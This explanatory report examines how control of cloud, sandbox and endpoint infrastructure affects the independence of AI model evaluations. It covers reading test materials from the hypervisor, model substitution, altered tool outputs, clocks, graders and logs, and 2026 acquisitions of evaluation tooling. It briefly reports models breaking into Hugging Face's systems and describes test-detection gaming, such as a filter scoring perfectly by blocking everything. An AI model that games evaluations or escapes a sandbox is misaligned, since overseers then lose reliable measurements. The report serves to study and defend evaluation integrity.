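# Infrastructure ownership and the independence of AI evaluations

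## Who runs what in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The simplest evaluations score a model's answers to a series of questions. Others give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and record the steps it takes. Companies that build AI models use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of six large AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

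Discussions of independence mostly concern money and staff, but independence also depends on who controls the computers used in an evaluation. An evaluator can examine a model only through computers, and whoever administers a computer can generally read what is on it and change what it does. The computers' owner might therefore be able to read a secret test, alter a score or let a model reach the internet, and the evaluator might not notice.

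The evaluator is the person or organization that tests an AI system and reports the result. It may be a nonprofit such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a consulting firm, a university group, a government agency, or a team inside the developer, the company that built the model. The compute provider supplies the machines the evaluation runs on. It can be a cloud company, a smaller firm that rents out ready-made test environments, or the developer itself.

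### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can fix a faulty program without any hint of where the fault is. This is an agent test, meaning that the model acts through software tools as well as writing answers. The evaluator's test materials are the prompt, the task files, the answer key and the grading code. A program called the test harness reads them and runs the test, normally on a machine that the evaluator administers, either its own server or a rented one.

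The harness sends the prompt to a model endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's text. Many developers keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) private, in which case the developer, or a cloud company working for it, runs the endpoint. The evaluator names a model in the request and has to trust that this model wrote the text it gets back. Serving a different model, or a different configuration of the same one, is called model substitution. If the weights are published, the evaluator can also run the model on its own hardware or hire a company to run it.

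In an agent test, the reply usually contains an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness extracts the command and passes it to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model may act, because the endpoint does not carry out actions itself. The machine under the sandbox may belong to the evaluator, a cloud company or a specialist supplier, and ownership varies most at this step. Keeping the model's actions inside the test environment is called containment, and network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. Egress is legitimate when, for example, a model needs to download a software library, but it can also be part of an attack. DW reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

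The harness then adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the endpoint again. The model replies with another command, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. A grader then scores the work. For a repair task, the grader is often a script that runs hidden checks on the repaired program, on a machine that the evaluator controls or rents. For free-text answers, it is often a second model, so the evaluator also depends on the company that operates that model's endpoint, which may be the developer under test or one of its competitors. Finally, the harness writes a log of prompts, replies, commands, outputs, times and scores. The evaluator normally holds the account where the log is stored, but the disks may well belong to a cloud company.

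All of this together, the test code, sandbox, tools, network and logs with the machines that execute them, is the runtime.

### The layers under a test

Each machine in the loop has layers that different people may administer. The table shows the usual division when an evaluator rents it from a cloud company.

| Layer | What it does | Usual administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Supplies processors, memory, disks and network cards | Cloud company |
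| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into virtual machines and controls their memory, clock, disks and network | Cloud company |
| Operating system | Runs programs inside one virtual machine and gives them files and connections | Evaluator or sandbox supplier |
| Container | Walls off a group of programs from others on the same operating system | Evaluator or sandbox supplier |
| Test harness | Sends prompts, passes on commands, collects outputs | Evaluator |
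| Model endpoint | Takes requests and returns the model's text | Developer or its cloud company |

Unlike the other items in this list, the model endpoint normally runs on separate machines with their own hardware and operating system. An evaluator can therefore control every layer under its sandbox without controlling any under the endpoint.

The host is whoever has administrative control of the layer beneath the runtime, including the hypervisor and the physical machine. This is a strong position because a program reaches the physical machine only through the layers below it. For example, the harness gets the time of day from the operating system, which in a virtual machine gets it from a clock that the hypervisor provides. The hypervisor can also delay or block a correction from an internet time server, because the correction would arrive through a virtual network card. Similarly, when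 the operating system requests a block of data from what looks like a disk, the hypervisor supplies the bytes. No program inside the virtual machine can bypass the hypervisor to compare those bytes with the physical disk.

Memory matters most, since it holds the prompts, the answer key and the score while the test runs. The hypervisor maintains the tables that map each virtual machine's memory onto the physical chips, so its administrator can ordinarily read or alter that memory. A checking program inside the virtual machine is a weak defence, because the administrator can alter that program too. Higher layers have no such control over lower ones, so a program in a container would have to exploit a security flaw to change the hypervisor. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical machines without a hypervisor of their own, which removes one layer of control, but the company still controls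 the building, the network and usually the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware).

Encryption only partly limits the host's power. A host cannot read an encrypted file without the key, but the harness has to decrypt the file to use it, and the key and contents are then ordinarily in memory that the host can reach. Some processors address this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor designed to keep code and data from the host's software. A TEE usually comes with remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that lets outsiders check which software it has loaded. An evaluator who relies on these features still has to trust the processor's maker.

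An evaluator may also rely on more than one infrastructure company, even if it has only a single contract. Deutscher (2026), in *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*, reported that Modal, which sells sandboxes, rents hardware from more than 20 cloud providers, and that customers' work can continue on other clouds when one has technical trouble. The cloud provider running an evaluator's test could therefore change from one run to the next.

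### Five ownership patterns

The host's relation to the developer determines whether it has a reason to do what is technically possible. Five arrangements cover most cases. One evaluation can combine several of them, since different companies may host the sandbox, the endpoint and the log.

An evaluator that owns its machines hosts the harness, the sandbox and the log itself, and it can also host the endpoint if the model's weights are published. If the model is private, the developer hosts the endpoint, and the evaluator depends on the developer for access. The developer may also grant that access as a favour. METR disclosed, as NPR reported, that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses when working with AI companies' products, and that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies. METR also said that it takes no other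 payment from AI companies and decides its own research methods.

An evaluator that rents from a cloud company with no connection to the developer gives up control of the lower layers. The company has the same technical power as any other host, but no obvious commercial reason to use it in the developer's favour. Establishing that there is no connection is difficult. An evaluator that rents through a firm like Modal would first have to ask which cloud its sandbox runs on.

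A cloud company may also invest in the developer or sell to it. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI, according to an Axios figure cited in Infobae's *OpenAI comprará una startup que almacena código para competir con GitHub* (2026). An evaluator that tests an OpenAI model in a sandbox on Azure is therefore using infrastructure run by a part-owner of OpenAI. It is unclear how that stake would affect Microsoft's conduct. A shareholder gains when the developer's model does well, but the two companies also compete in several areas, as Infobae notes, and a cloud company that tampered with a customer's work would put the rest of its business at risk. A chip supplier differs from a cloud company because selling a chip does not in itself give the seller administrative control of the machine that contains it.

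Some evaluators work inside the developer's systems. The developer's in-house testers routinely do, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access. The developer then also provides the compute, and the endpoint, the sandbox and the log can all be on its machines. The evaluator gives up control of the runtime and may in return see much that an outsider would not.

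In the remaining arrangement, a developer or compute provider buys the company that makes the evaluator's tools or supplies its sandbox. An evaluator may choose an independent supplier and find months later that the supplier belongs to a company whose model the evaluator tests.

### Purchases of tools and sandboxes in 2026

Buyers announced at least four such deals in 2026. A purchase shows common ownership but not interference. It may give the buyer a capability to influence, which is the technical or commercial power to change what an evaluator observes or reports. Actual influence is a use of that power that changed an observation or report. Showing it would require evidence about a particular test, and the companies' announcements contain none. They do show that the buyers acquired quite different things.

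Promptfoo makes a free tool for writing and running tests of AI models, including red-teaming tests, in which the tester tries to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo therefore concerns the harness. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on March 9 and said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. By April, Promptfoo described itself on GitHub as "now part of OpenAI" but gave no closing date. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

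Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". The tool's licence and design probably protect an evaluator better than this promise does. Its MIT licence lets anyone read the code, copy it and keep using an old version, and the tool runs on the user's own machine. OpenAI can decide what the next version does by default, but it does not host anyone's tests. The GitHub page tells users that their prompts never leave their machine, but this cannot be true for tests of hosted models, because the tool has to send the prompts to the model's endpoint.

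OpenAI bought Ona, formerly Gitpod, whose software is closer to the sandbox. It runs AI agents in cloud environments that keep going after the user closes the laptop. According to Techzine, it can block a chosen program even if someone renames it, keep agents away from files that hold credentials, stop connections to servers that look malicious, and delete the sandbox when the task ends. Such settings could change the score in an evaluation. A model that cannot run a standard tool will do worse on a task that calls for it, and the evaluator may attribute the failure to the model.

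OpenAI announced its purchase of Ona in June 2026, subject to regulatory approval, and Ona said the two companies would stay separate until the deal closed. OpenAI has committed to having agents work inside the customer's own cloud and letting the customer decide where they run and what they can reach. OpenAI supplies the model and the orchestration (the software that starts agents and directs their work). Its announcement includes no promise to support other developers' models. An evaluator using this product to test an OpenAI model would rent the machines from a cloud company but get both the model and the software that directs the sandbox from OpenAI, so checking the evaluation's independence would involve more than asking who owns the hardware.

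Baseten, a compute provider that runs models for customers, acquired Blaxel, which gives every agent its own microVM (a small virtual machine). *Baseten acquires AI agent sandbox startup Blaxel* (Dina, 2026) reported the deal on September 10, with the terms undisclosed. In their joint statement, the companies treated the acquisition as complete and described a plan for a platform on which "agent execution, inference, and training run on one system" (inference is the running of a trained model). Blaxel's *Infrastructure for the agent economy* assures customers that the platform, the team and the support contacts will stay the same, but neither company promised neutrality. The plan matters more to evaluators than the change of owner, because an evaluator testing an open-weight model on the combined platform would rely on one company for both the endpoint and the sandbox. Previously, the evaluator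 might have used two companies that each saw part of the test, and could have compared their records.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, announced in September, is the largest of the four deals and the least directly related to sandboxes. Hugging Face distributes more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and an evaluator may well get an open-weight model or a public set of test questions from it. Nvidia put the price at $12.93 billion and pledged that the platform would stay open to every model builder, support many clouds and types of chip, and not require users to have Nvidia hardware. Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke to CNBC of an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", as quoted by DW. Nvidia's pledges cover users' choice of models and machines, but not who at Nvidia could read a private dataset on the platform, which an evaluator with unpublished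 test questions would want to know.

Nvidia also has several interests at once. It publishes its own models and, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which relies on two unnamed sources, it backs both Anthropic and OpenAI. The same report says the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, and adds that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. On December 4 the purchase still awaited regulatory clearance and was planned to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until it closes, Nvidia is an investor in Hugging Face but does not own it.

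## What the owner of the runtime can see

An evaluator has to load unpublished test questions onto a computer to use them, and the host of that computer has several ways to read them. The most thorough is to inspect the evaluator's virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that runs it. Security researchers worked out how to do this more than twenty years ago to protect the machines they were inspecting.

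### Reading a virtual machine from below

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) gave the name "virtual machine introspection" to the technique of inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyse the software running in it. A detection program inside the machine can monitor its activity closely, but an intruder who takes over the machine can disable the program. A program that watches only the network is harder to attack but detects little of what happens inside the machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore put the detector outside the virtual machine and connected it to the hypervisor. They built a prototype, Livewire, and used it to detect real attacks.

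Livewire relies on the hypervisor's one-way control over the virtual machine. Besides reading memory and disks, the hypervisor can read the processor's registers, intercept some operations, and save the machine's entire state for later study. In an evaluation, the evaluator's harness is in the position of the suspected intruder, and the isolation that protected Livewire from attackers would also make it hard for the evaluator to detect monitoring.

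Introspection takes some work because the runtime's owner sees raw memory and register values, without labels showing which bytes belong to which file. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used their knowledge of the operating system's internal structures to interpret the data. They also warned that an intruder who altered those structures could mislead the detector, although a simple search for known patterns would still work. Such a search would probably find test materials easily, since prompts and answer keys are mostly plain text.

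The usual kinds of encryption do not prevent this because they protect data in storage and in transit, but not in use. An encrypted answer key becomes readable in memory once the harness decrypts it. The harness also composes each prompt in memory as plain text and encrypts it with a session key held there too, so anyone with a copy of that memory can read the prompt and decrypt the connection. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect data in use. If the evaluator's own machines exchange unencrypted traffic, for example when the harness writes to a log database, the host can read it without accessing memory.

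A host that cannot read any content still has the metadata it needs to run its business, including the name on the account, when each machine started and stopped, how much data it sent and which network addresses it contacted. Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it was sent or roughly how long it was. If a well-known evaluator ran 200 tasks ten times each over a weekend, the cloud company would see the evaluator's account start 2,000 short-lived sandboxes while its harness exchanged traffic with one developer's endpoint. An employee who looked at these records could reasonably guess that the evaluator was testing that developer's model, but would not learn any of the test questions.

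### The cloud companies' reply

Cloud companies answer that they can design their systems so that no employee can use the hypervisor to read memory. The best-known example is the Nitro System of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which combines special hardware cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori concedes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, but writes that Nitro has no equivalent of an all-powerful administrator account. Employees who maintain a server can use only a fixed set of commands, AWS logs every use, and none of the commands can reach a customer's data.

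AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review these claims. The resulting report, *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assessed seven statements, including that no employee can log in to the underlying host and that hosts run only tested and signed software. It concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven. The reviewers examined the administrative commands, which employees could use them and how AWS develops and deploys them, and they looked for other ways in. They relied on AWS's documents, shared screens and interviews with Nitro engineers. They did no hands-on testing and said they could not attest that the implementation matched the design.

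The consultants also left out physical security, the Nitro cards, the firmware and the hypervisor. The hypervisor is the most important omission for an evaluator because it controls memory. Liguori's summary, that NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims, is fair about the design, but the review did not test the servers that customers rent. Two of the seven statements cover only encrypted disks and encrypted network traffic, so an evaluator who leaves a disk unencrypted gets less protection.

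Much still depends on AWS's updates. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS engineers write the cards' firmware and can update it while customers' machines are running, with almost no noticeable effect. AWS signs each update, but a signature shows who approved the software, not whether it is harmless. The protection is therefore strongest against a single curious employee. Redford and Kuan concluded that even someone with operator or developer access could not get unauthorized code into the system. AWS as a company could still authorize a change that made memory readable, and a customer would probably not notice. The consultants' answer is partly that access to customers' data runs against AWS's business goals. That seems right for ordinary customers, but an evaluator would have to ask whether it also holds when testing a model in which the cloud company has a stake.

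AWS has since strengthened its technical protections. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small part of the hypervisor that handles all access to customers' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this code keeps unauthorized parties from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. The engine runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. AWS has also written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms, according to a 2026 AWS presentation.

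These measures keep out AWS's staff, though AWS still has the metadata. They don't necessarily keep out other companies involved in running the evaluator's test. A sandbox supplier that rents machines from AWS may still administer the operating system and be able to read the files there. A supplier that uses several clouds, as Modal does, may also run the test on a cloud other than AWS.

The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* argues that policy debates often concentrate on limiting what cloud companies can see when they should focus on keeping adversaries out. An outside thief may well be more likely than a cloud employee to read an evaluator's files. But independence is a narrower concern than security, and a thief usually has less reason to help the developer under test than a cloud provider that owns part of it.

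### What reaches the developer

If the developer runs the model endpoint, it can normally read the prompts without introspection, because the server needs their text in readable form to compute the model's replies. In an agent test, the conversation it receives also includes the model's commands, their output and the contents of any task file the model has opened. The table compares this with what a separate cloud company can see when it hosts the harness, sandbox and grader on ordinary virtual machines, without encrypted memory or restrictions like Nitro's.

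| Information | Cloud company | Developer at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Can search memory for them | Receives them as readable text |
| Commands and their output | Can search memory for them | Receives them with the next request |
| Answer key and grading code | Can find them in memory during grading | Does not normally receive them |
| Scores | Can find them in memory or an unencrypted log | Can sometimes work them out from the replies |
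| Account, timing and volume | Has them for the machines | Has them for the requests |

The third row has an exception. If the evaluator uses one of the developer's models as the grader, the developer also receives the grading prompt, which often contains the correct answer.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that an evaluator who uses a developer's endpoint has to take the developer's word that it is not logging the requests. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their data, but when the paper was written it was unclear whether this applied to outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. Verification is hard because the evaluator receives the same reply whether or not the developer copies the prompt.

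Some benchmark makers deal with the problem by giving up some secrecy. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, test models such as OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set that they accept may leak, and keep a fully private set away from commercial endpoints. This limits the damage, but it also prevents anyone from running the fully private set on a model that only its developer hosts.

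### How visibility could do harm

Seeing a test usually damages it only if the information reaches a person or system that can use it. How far the information has to travel depends on where it starts.

Test materials can leak into training most directly through the developer, if it keeps the evaluator's requests and its staff include them in the training data for a later model. This can happen without bad intent if the endpoint saves requests by default and a data-collection program takes in everything saved. A leak from an unconnected cloud company would take more deliberate effort. An employee would have to extract the test from a customer's machine and give it to the developer, which would then have to train on it. If the cloud company trains its own models, the materials could enter training without leaving the company.

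The damage is mainly to later tests, because the model under test has normally finished training. A successor trained on the questions may score higher without being better at new problems. The prompts could be enough even without an answer key, since the developer can often produce the answers. Leaking some tests is also dangerous even if nobody trains on them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity, whose questions may contain harmful information.

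Recognizing an evaluator's traffic is even easier if the developer issued the account, because the account name identifies the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected official tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. They argue that an AI developer would not need such a sophisticated detector, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

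Recognizing an evaluator's account distorts a result only if the people who know about the account tell the people or software running the endpoint to treat it differently. They might do this because customers prefer a different version of the model from the one that does best in an audit. An evaluator can make recognition harder by using an ordinary customer account under another name. The developer would then have to recognize the prompts or the pattern of requests, or give the cloud company the address the requests come from and ask which customer rents that machine. Even a cloud company with no power over the model could therefore help a developer single out an evaluator.

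A developer who knows the evaluation method can distort the result without knowing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues imagine a classifier that the evaluator will judge by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. The developer can raise that rate even if other measures of the classifier's performance get worse. In the extreme case, a filter for harmful requests could score 100% by blocking every request.

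The developer may also know the findings before the evaluator publishes them, because it has the model's replies and can grade many of them itself. This causes harm only if someone works out the results from the logs and passes them to the people who handle the model's release or publicity. Those people could block the exact prompts that caused trouble, so that readers who tried the published examples would find nothing wrong, or they could press the evaluator to soften its report. A cloud company with only metadata could tell an interested developer that a test had taken place but not how it went. Early knowledge can also be useful, since a developer that hears of a dangerous flaw can fix it before criminals read about it. Independence depends on whether the evaluator chose when to tell the developer.

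### Mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues treat these conflicts as a problem of mutual privacy, which they define with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Similarly, *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

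*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

The owner's secrets include the model's weights, its training data and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators often want access to some of these things, such as a version of the model without safeguards, to measure what it can do. Evaluators also want to protect their questions and methods, while the owner wants assurance that they follow the agreed rules and handle sensitive access securely.

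The second overlap is smaller than it looks, because the owner needs assurance about the evaluator's conduct, not necessarily the test questions. Reading everything the evaluator sends is the easiest way to get that assurance. If the owner could get it by other means, the evaluator could keep its questions private.

Developers still have serious reasons for wanting to watch. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets them out, drawing on consultation with 39 experts. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. One risk it describes is distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of queries and trains a copy on its replies. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Other risks are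 that criminals steal an evaluator's login details, or that an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends. In 2023, after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, the full model, including its weights, leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators share responsibility for logging and reviewing sessions and monitoring unusual activity, and that developers review query patterns. They also propose contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer within a set number of hours about any "dual-use" capability, meaning one with both harmless and harmful uses. Under such a contract, the developer would learn the most serious findings early even if it never looked at a log.

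The RUSI framework's seven main risk categories, however, concern threats to the developer's model and access systems, and none covers a developer that reads an evaluator's tests. Its controls also differ in how much they reveal to the developer about those tests. A developer could probably spot a crude attempt at distillation from the number and timing of requests, but it would usually need to read the requests to tell whether an evaluator is trying to bypass the model's safeguards in ways the agreement forbids.

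Developers can also argue that secrecy makes evaluations worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the evaluators' method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer could share its knowledge without seeing the evaluator's plans, by giving the evaluator more information and deeper access. The evaluator might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they think independence may be worth that time. Their reply is convincing for tests the evaluator wants to reuse, but weaker for a one-off search for flaws, where there are no reusable questions to protect and the developer's help may matter more.

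Most of the technical proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the developer. One would let an evaluator run its own code on a private model, but only after the model's owner had read and approved the code. The researchers knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that an endpoint's operator was not logging requests. A neutral intermediary could, without any new technology, watch the evaluation and tell each side only what it needed to know. But the developer would have to give up some control, and it can refuse the test if it dislikes the terms, as long as outside evaluations are voluntary.

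## What the owner of the runtime can change or withhold

A host that can read a test can often change it too. The table lists six points where a change would alter what the evaluator observes. It applies to ordinary virtual machines, without encrypted memory or restrictions like those of AWS's Nitro System.

| Point | What the evaluator would see | What the change requires | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
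| Model that answers | Plausible replies, perhaps better or worse than the named model's | Control of the endpoint; knowing the evaluator's account | Developer or its cloud company |
| Model settings | Replies that are shorter, slower or slightly less accurate | Control of the endpoint; no knowledge of the test | Developer or its cloud company |
| Tool results | A model that reacts sensibly to a wrong output | Control of the sandbox; usually close knowledge of the task | Sandbox supplier or the cloud company beneath it |
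| Clock | More or fewer timeouts | Control of the hypervisor; knowing that the test has time limits | Cloud company |
| Grader's inputs | An ordinary pass or fail | Access to the grading machine; knowing which files the grader reads | Whoever hosts the grader |
| Stored log | A record with no visible gap | Write access to the disk or database; knowing the log's format | Whoever hosts the log |

An evaluator that owns its machines but tests a private model faces only the risks at the endpoint, while one that works inside the developer's systems can face all six. A developer that already runs the endpoint can also gain control of the tool results by buying a sandbox supplier.

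The evidence on these points comes from accidents, commercial services that may be cutting costs, and experiments that testers ran on their own systems. It indicates how much a change could affect a result, but it does not show that any host has used such a change against an evaluator.

### The model and its settings

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list the models a provider might serve in place of the one it named: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or retrained version, or another company's model. They mostly have in mind a provider that wants to save money, but add that a provider might also reroute requests when one version is overloaded; the evaluator gets fluent text in both cases.

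The provider could send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that nobody can detect this from a single response, though statistical tests on many responses can sometimes reveal it. Even a low rate of substitution could matter in an agent test, because each task takes many requests. If a different model answered a random 10% of requests, a task with 40 requests would have only a 1.5% chance of running entirely on the named model. The effect on the score would depend on how well the named model recovered from the other model's mistakes.

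As Cai and colleagues note, a provider could also recognize the test prompts and use the genuine model only for them. The result would be correct for the named model but would be weak evidence about the service the public uses.

Substitution can move a safety result in either direction. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares official endpoints with 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer the same models. Harmfulness scores on the unofficial services were sometimes about 0.23 points below the official figure and sometimes nearly twice that figure. These gaps don't prove that the services swapped models, since an unstable service can also behave differently.

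A provider can also run the same named model with different settings. One common choice is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 endpoints for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on a combined quality measure ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. These figures need some caution because the paper gives two different sizes for the gap on one mathematics test.

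Running a model at higher precision doesn't guarantee the same result. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether knowledge of later events affects a model's decisions about the past, ran one set of weights at three levels of precision. The 4-bit version matched the 8-bit reference, but the 16-bit version failed a stability check set in advance.

Providers of the same open-weight model also differ in speed and in context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). Context length matters in agent tests because the conversation grows with every command. Even a government may be unable to check how a model is served. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing models, reports that the site's team could not verify whether a private model's reply came from the model alone or also involved routing,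 tools or other processing. It also says that some providers of open-weight models may quantize them without explicitly disclosing it.

### Tool results, the clock, the grader and the log

During an agent test, the model learns about the sandbox only from the output of its commands. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, warn that a harness may shorten a long output and remove a test failure the model needed to see. The model may then continue as if its repair had worked. A host that altered outputs could have the same effect, and the log would accurately record the false output the model received and the reasonable mistake it then made.

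A fault in the sandbox can lower a model's scores without anyone knowing the task well, whereas steering the model towards a particular wrong answer would take close knowledge of the task. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) discusses repairs that the developer Z.ai made to the sandboxes of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One repair added a small package of system tools because the agent had crashed without it. Z.ai reported that environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

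The contents of a sandbox can also raise a score. Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro, a test of software repair, still contained later versions of the code, from which a model could copy the correct fix. When they removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, while most other models' scores changed by about a point or less. The containers were faulty by accident, but they illustrate how whoever prepares a sandbox can affect the scores.

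The clock, which the hypervisor provides, is a simpler target. If it ran 10% fast, a one-hour limit would expire after about 55 minutes of real time, and the timestamps in the log would still be consistent. The evaluator would see a few more timeouts and would probably find the cause only by comparing the times with those on a machine the host doesn't control.

Some evaluations report time as the result. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how quickly agents operate a desktop computer. It runs its sandboxes on Modal, and the sandbox that contains the desktop records the time. The agent's own timekeeping therefore cannot distort the measurement, but the evaluator has to trust Modal and the cloud companies Modal rents from.

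A host could also leave the grading code alone and change the files it reads. Something similar happened by accident in Terminal-Bench 2.0, when a broken build left one task's grader without the correct answer and it passed outputs that should have failed. Buchanan and colleagues found that the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. The risk depends partly on where a test grades the work. Terminal-Bench grades it in the container where the agent did it, so the same host runs both the agent's work and the grading. SWE-Bench-Pro copies the agent's changes into a separate container for grading, which an evaluator could run on another company's machine.

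Changes to the stored log could affect the score even if they left every answer alone. Evaluators often exclude runs that failed because of the infrastructure, and they use the recorded error to identify them. Anyone who could relabel a few of these records could move runs into or out of the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, scored 768 runs by eight agents and left another 341 unscored because of API or infrastructure failures. It counted timeouts and out-of-memory errors as the agent's own failures. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of trials from their analysis of why agents fail.

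Whole tasks can also go missing. According to the research institute Epoch AI, when OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure issues. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the test, which is more than the gap in scores between many pairs of leading models.

### Withholding

A host can also influence a test by withholding some of what the evaluator needs. This requires less access than altering data and usually requires no knowledge of the test. It is also harder to recognize as interference, because each form of withholding has an ordinary commercial use.

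Quotas and rate limits let a provider share scarce machines among its customers. A developer may cap requests per minute, and a cloud company may cap the number of sandboxes an account can start. The evaluator then completes fewer runs, which makes the result less certain. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points on a test of 200 tasks and about 14 on a test of 50.

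*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that rate limits may prevent evaluators who have only the public version of a model from getting statistically significant results. Short deadlines make this worse. The paper reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models. An evaluator with one week and a low rate limit may have to test fewer things or test them less thoroughly.

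Slow machines use up the time available for a task. Gupta and colleagues, who work for AWS, saw two cases of this in their own logs. When the model's endpoint could not keep up with all the tasks running at once, delays and retries used up time meant for solving problems. Tasks placed on the same machine shared its network connection and took longer to download the software they needed.

According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), a developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators cannot easily do the same. An outside score could therefore be lower than the developer's own even if both sides ran the test honestly. For the same reason, a regulator that gives an evaluator a right of access may need to set a minimum performance for that access.

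If a supplier keeps logs for only a few days, the evaluator may later be unable to check whether a surprising score came from wrong answers or stopped runs. The evaluator can avoid this problem by copying everything immediately, provided it knows the deletion date and the supplier exports complete records.

A suspended account can interrupt a test halfway, leaving results only for the tasks that ran first. The provider may have no bad motive, since an automatic abuse filter can mistake a test of hacking skills for a real attack. When a contract ends, the evaluator can no longer repeat its work. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need lasting access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, so that others can reproduce a result. An evaluator that hopes to renew its contract also has the incentive that METR disclosed, to stay on cordial terms with the provider.

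### How a limit becomes a recorded failure

Suppose a model has one hour to repair a program. The harness starts a timer, which counts the model's working time and every delay in the endpoint, the network and the sandbox. When the hour ends, the harness stops the agent, and the grader checks the files the agent has left. A repair that needed five more minutes usually fails. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts that reached grading passed, perhaps because the agent had finished the essential work and was still checking it.

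A memory limit works more abruptly. A container usually has a guaranteed amount of memory and a ceiling above which the system kills it. Anthropic explains that if the two are equal, a momentary rise in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Under the rules of Accelerate Bench, this counts as a failure by the agent, even if the model chose a sound approach and the program it started needed more memory than the container allowed.

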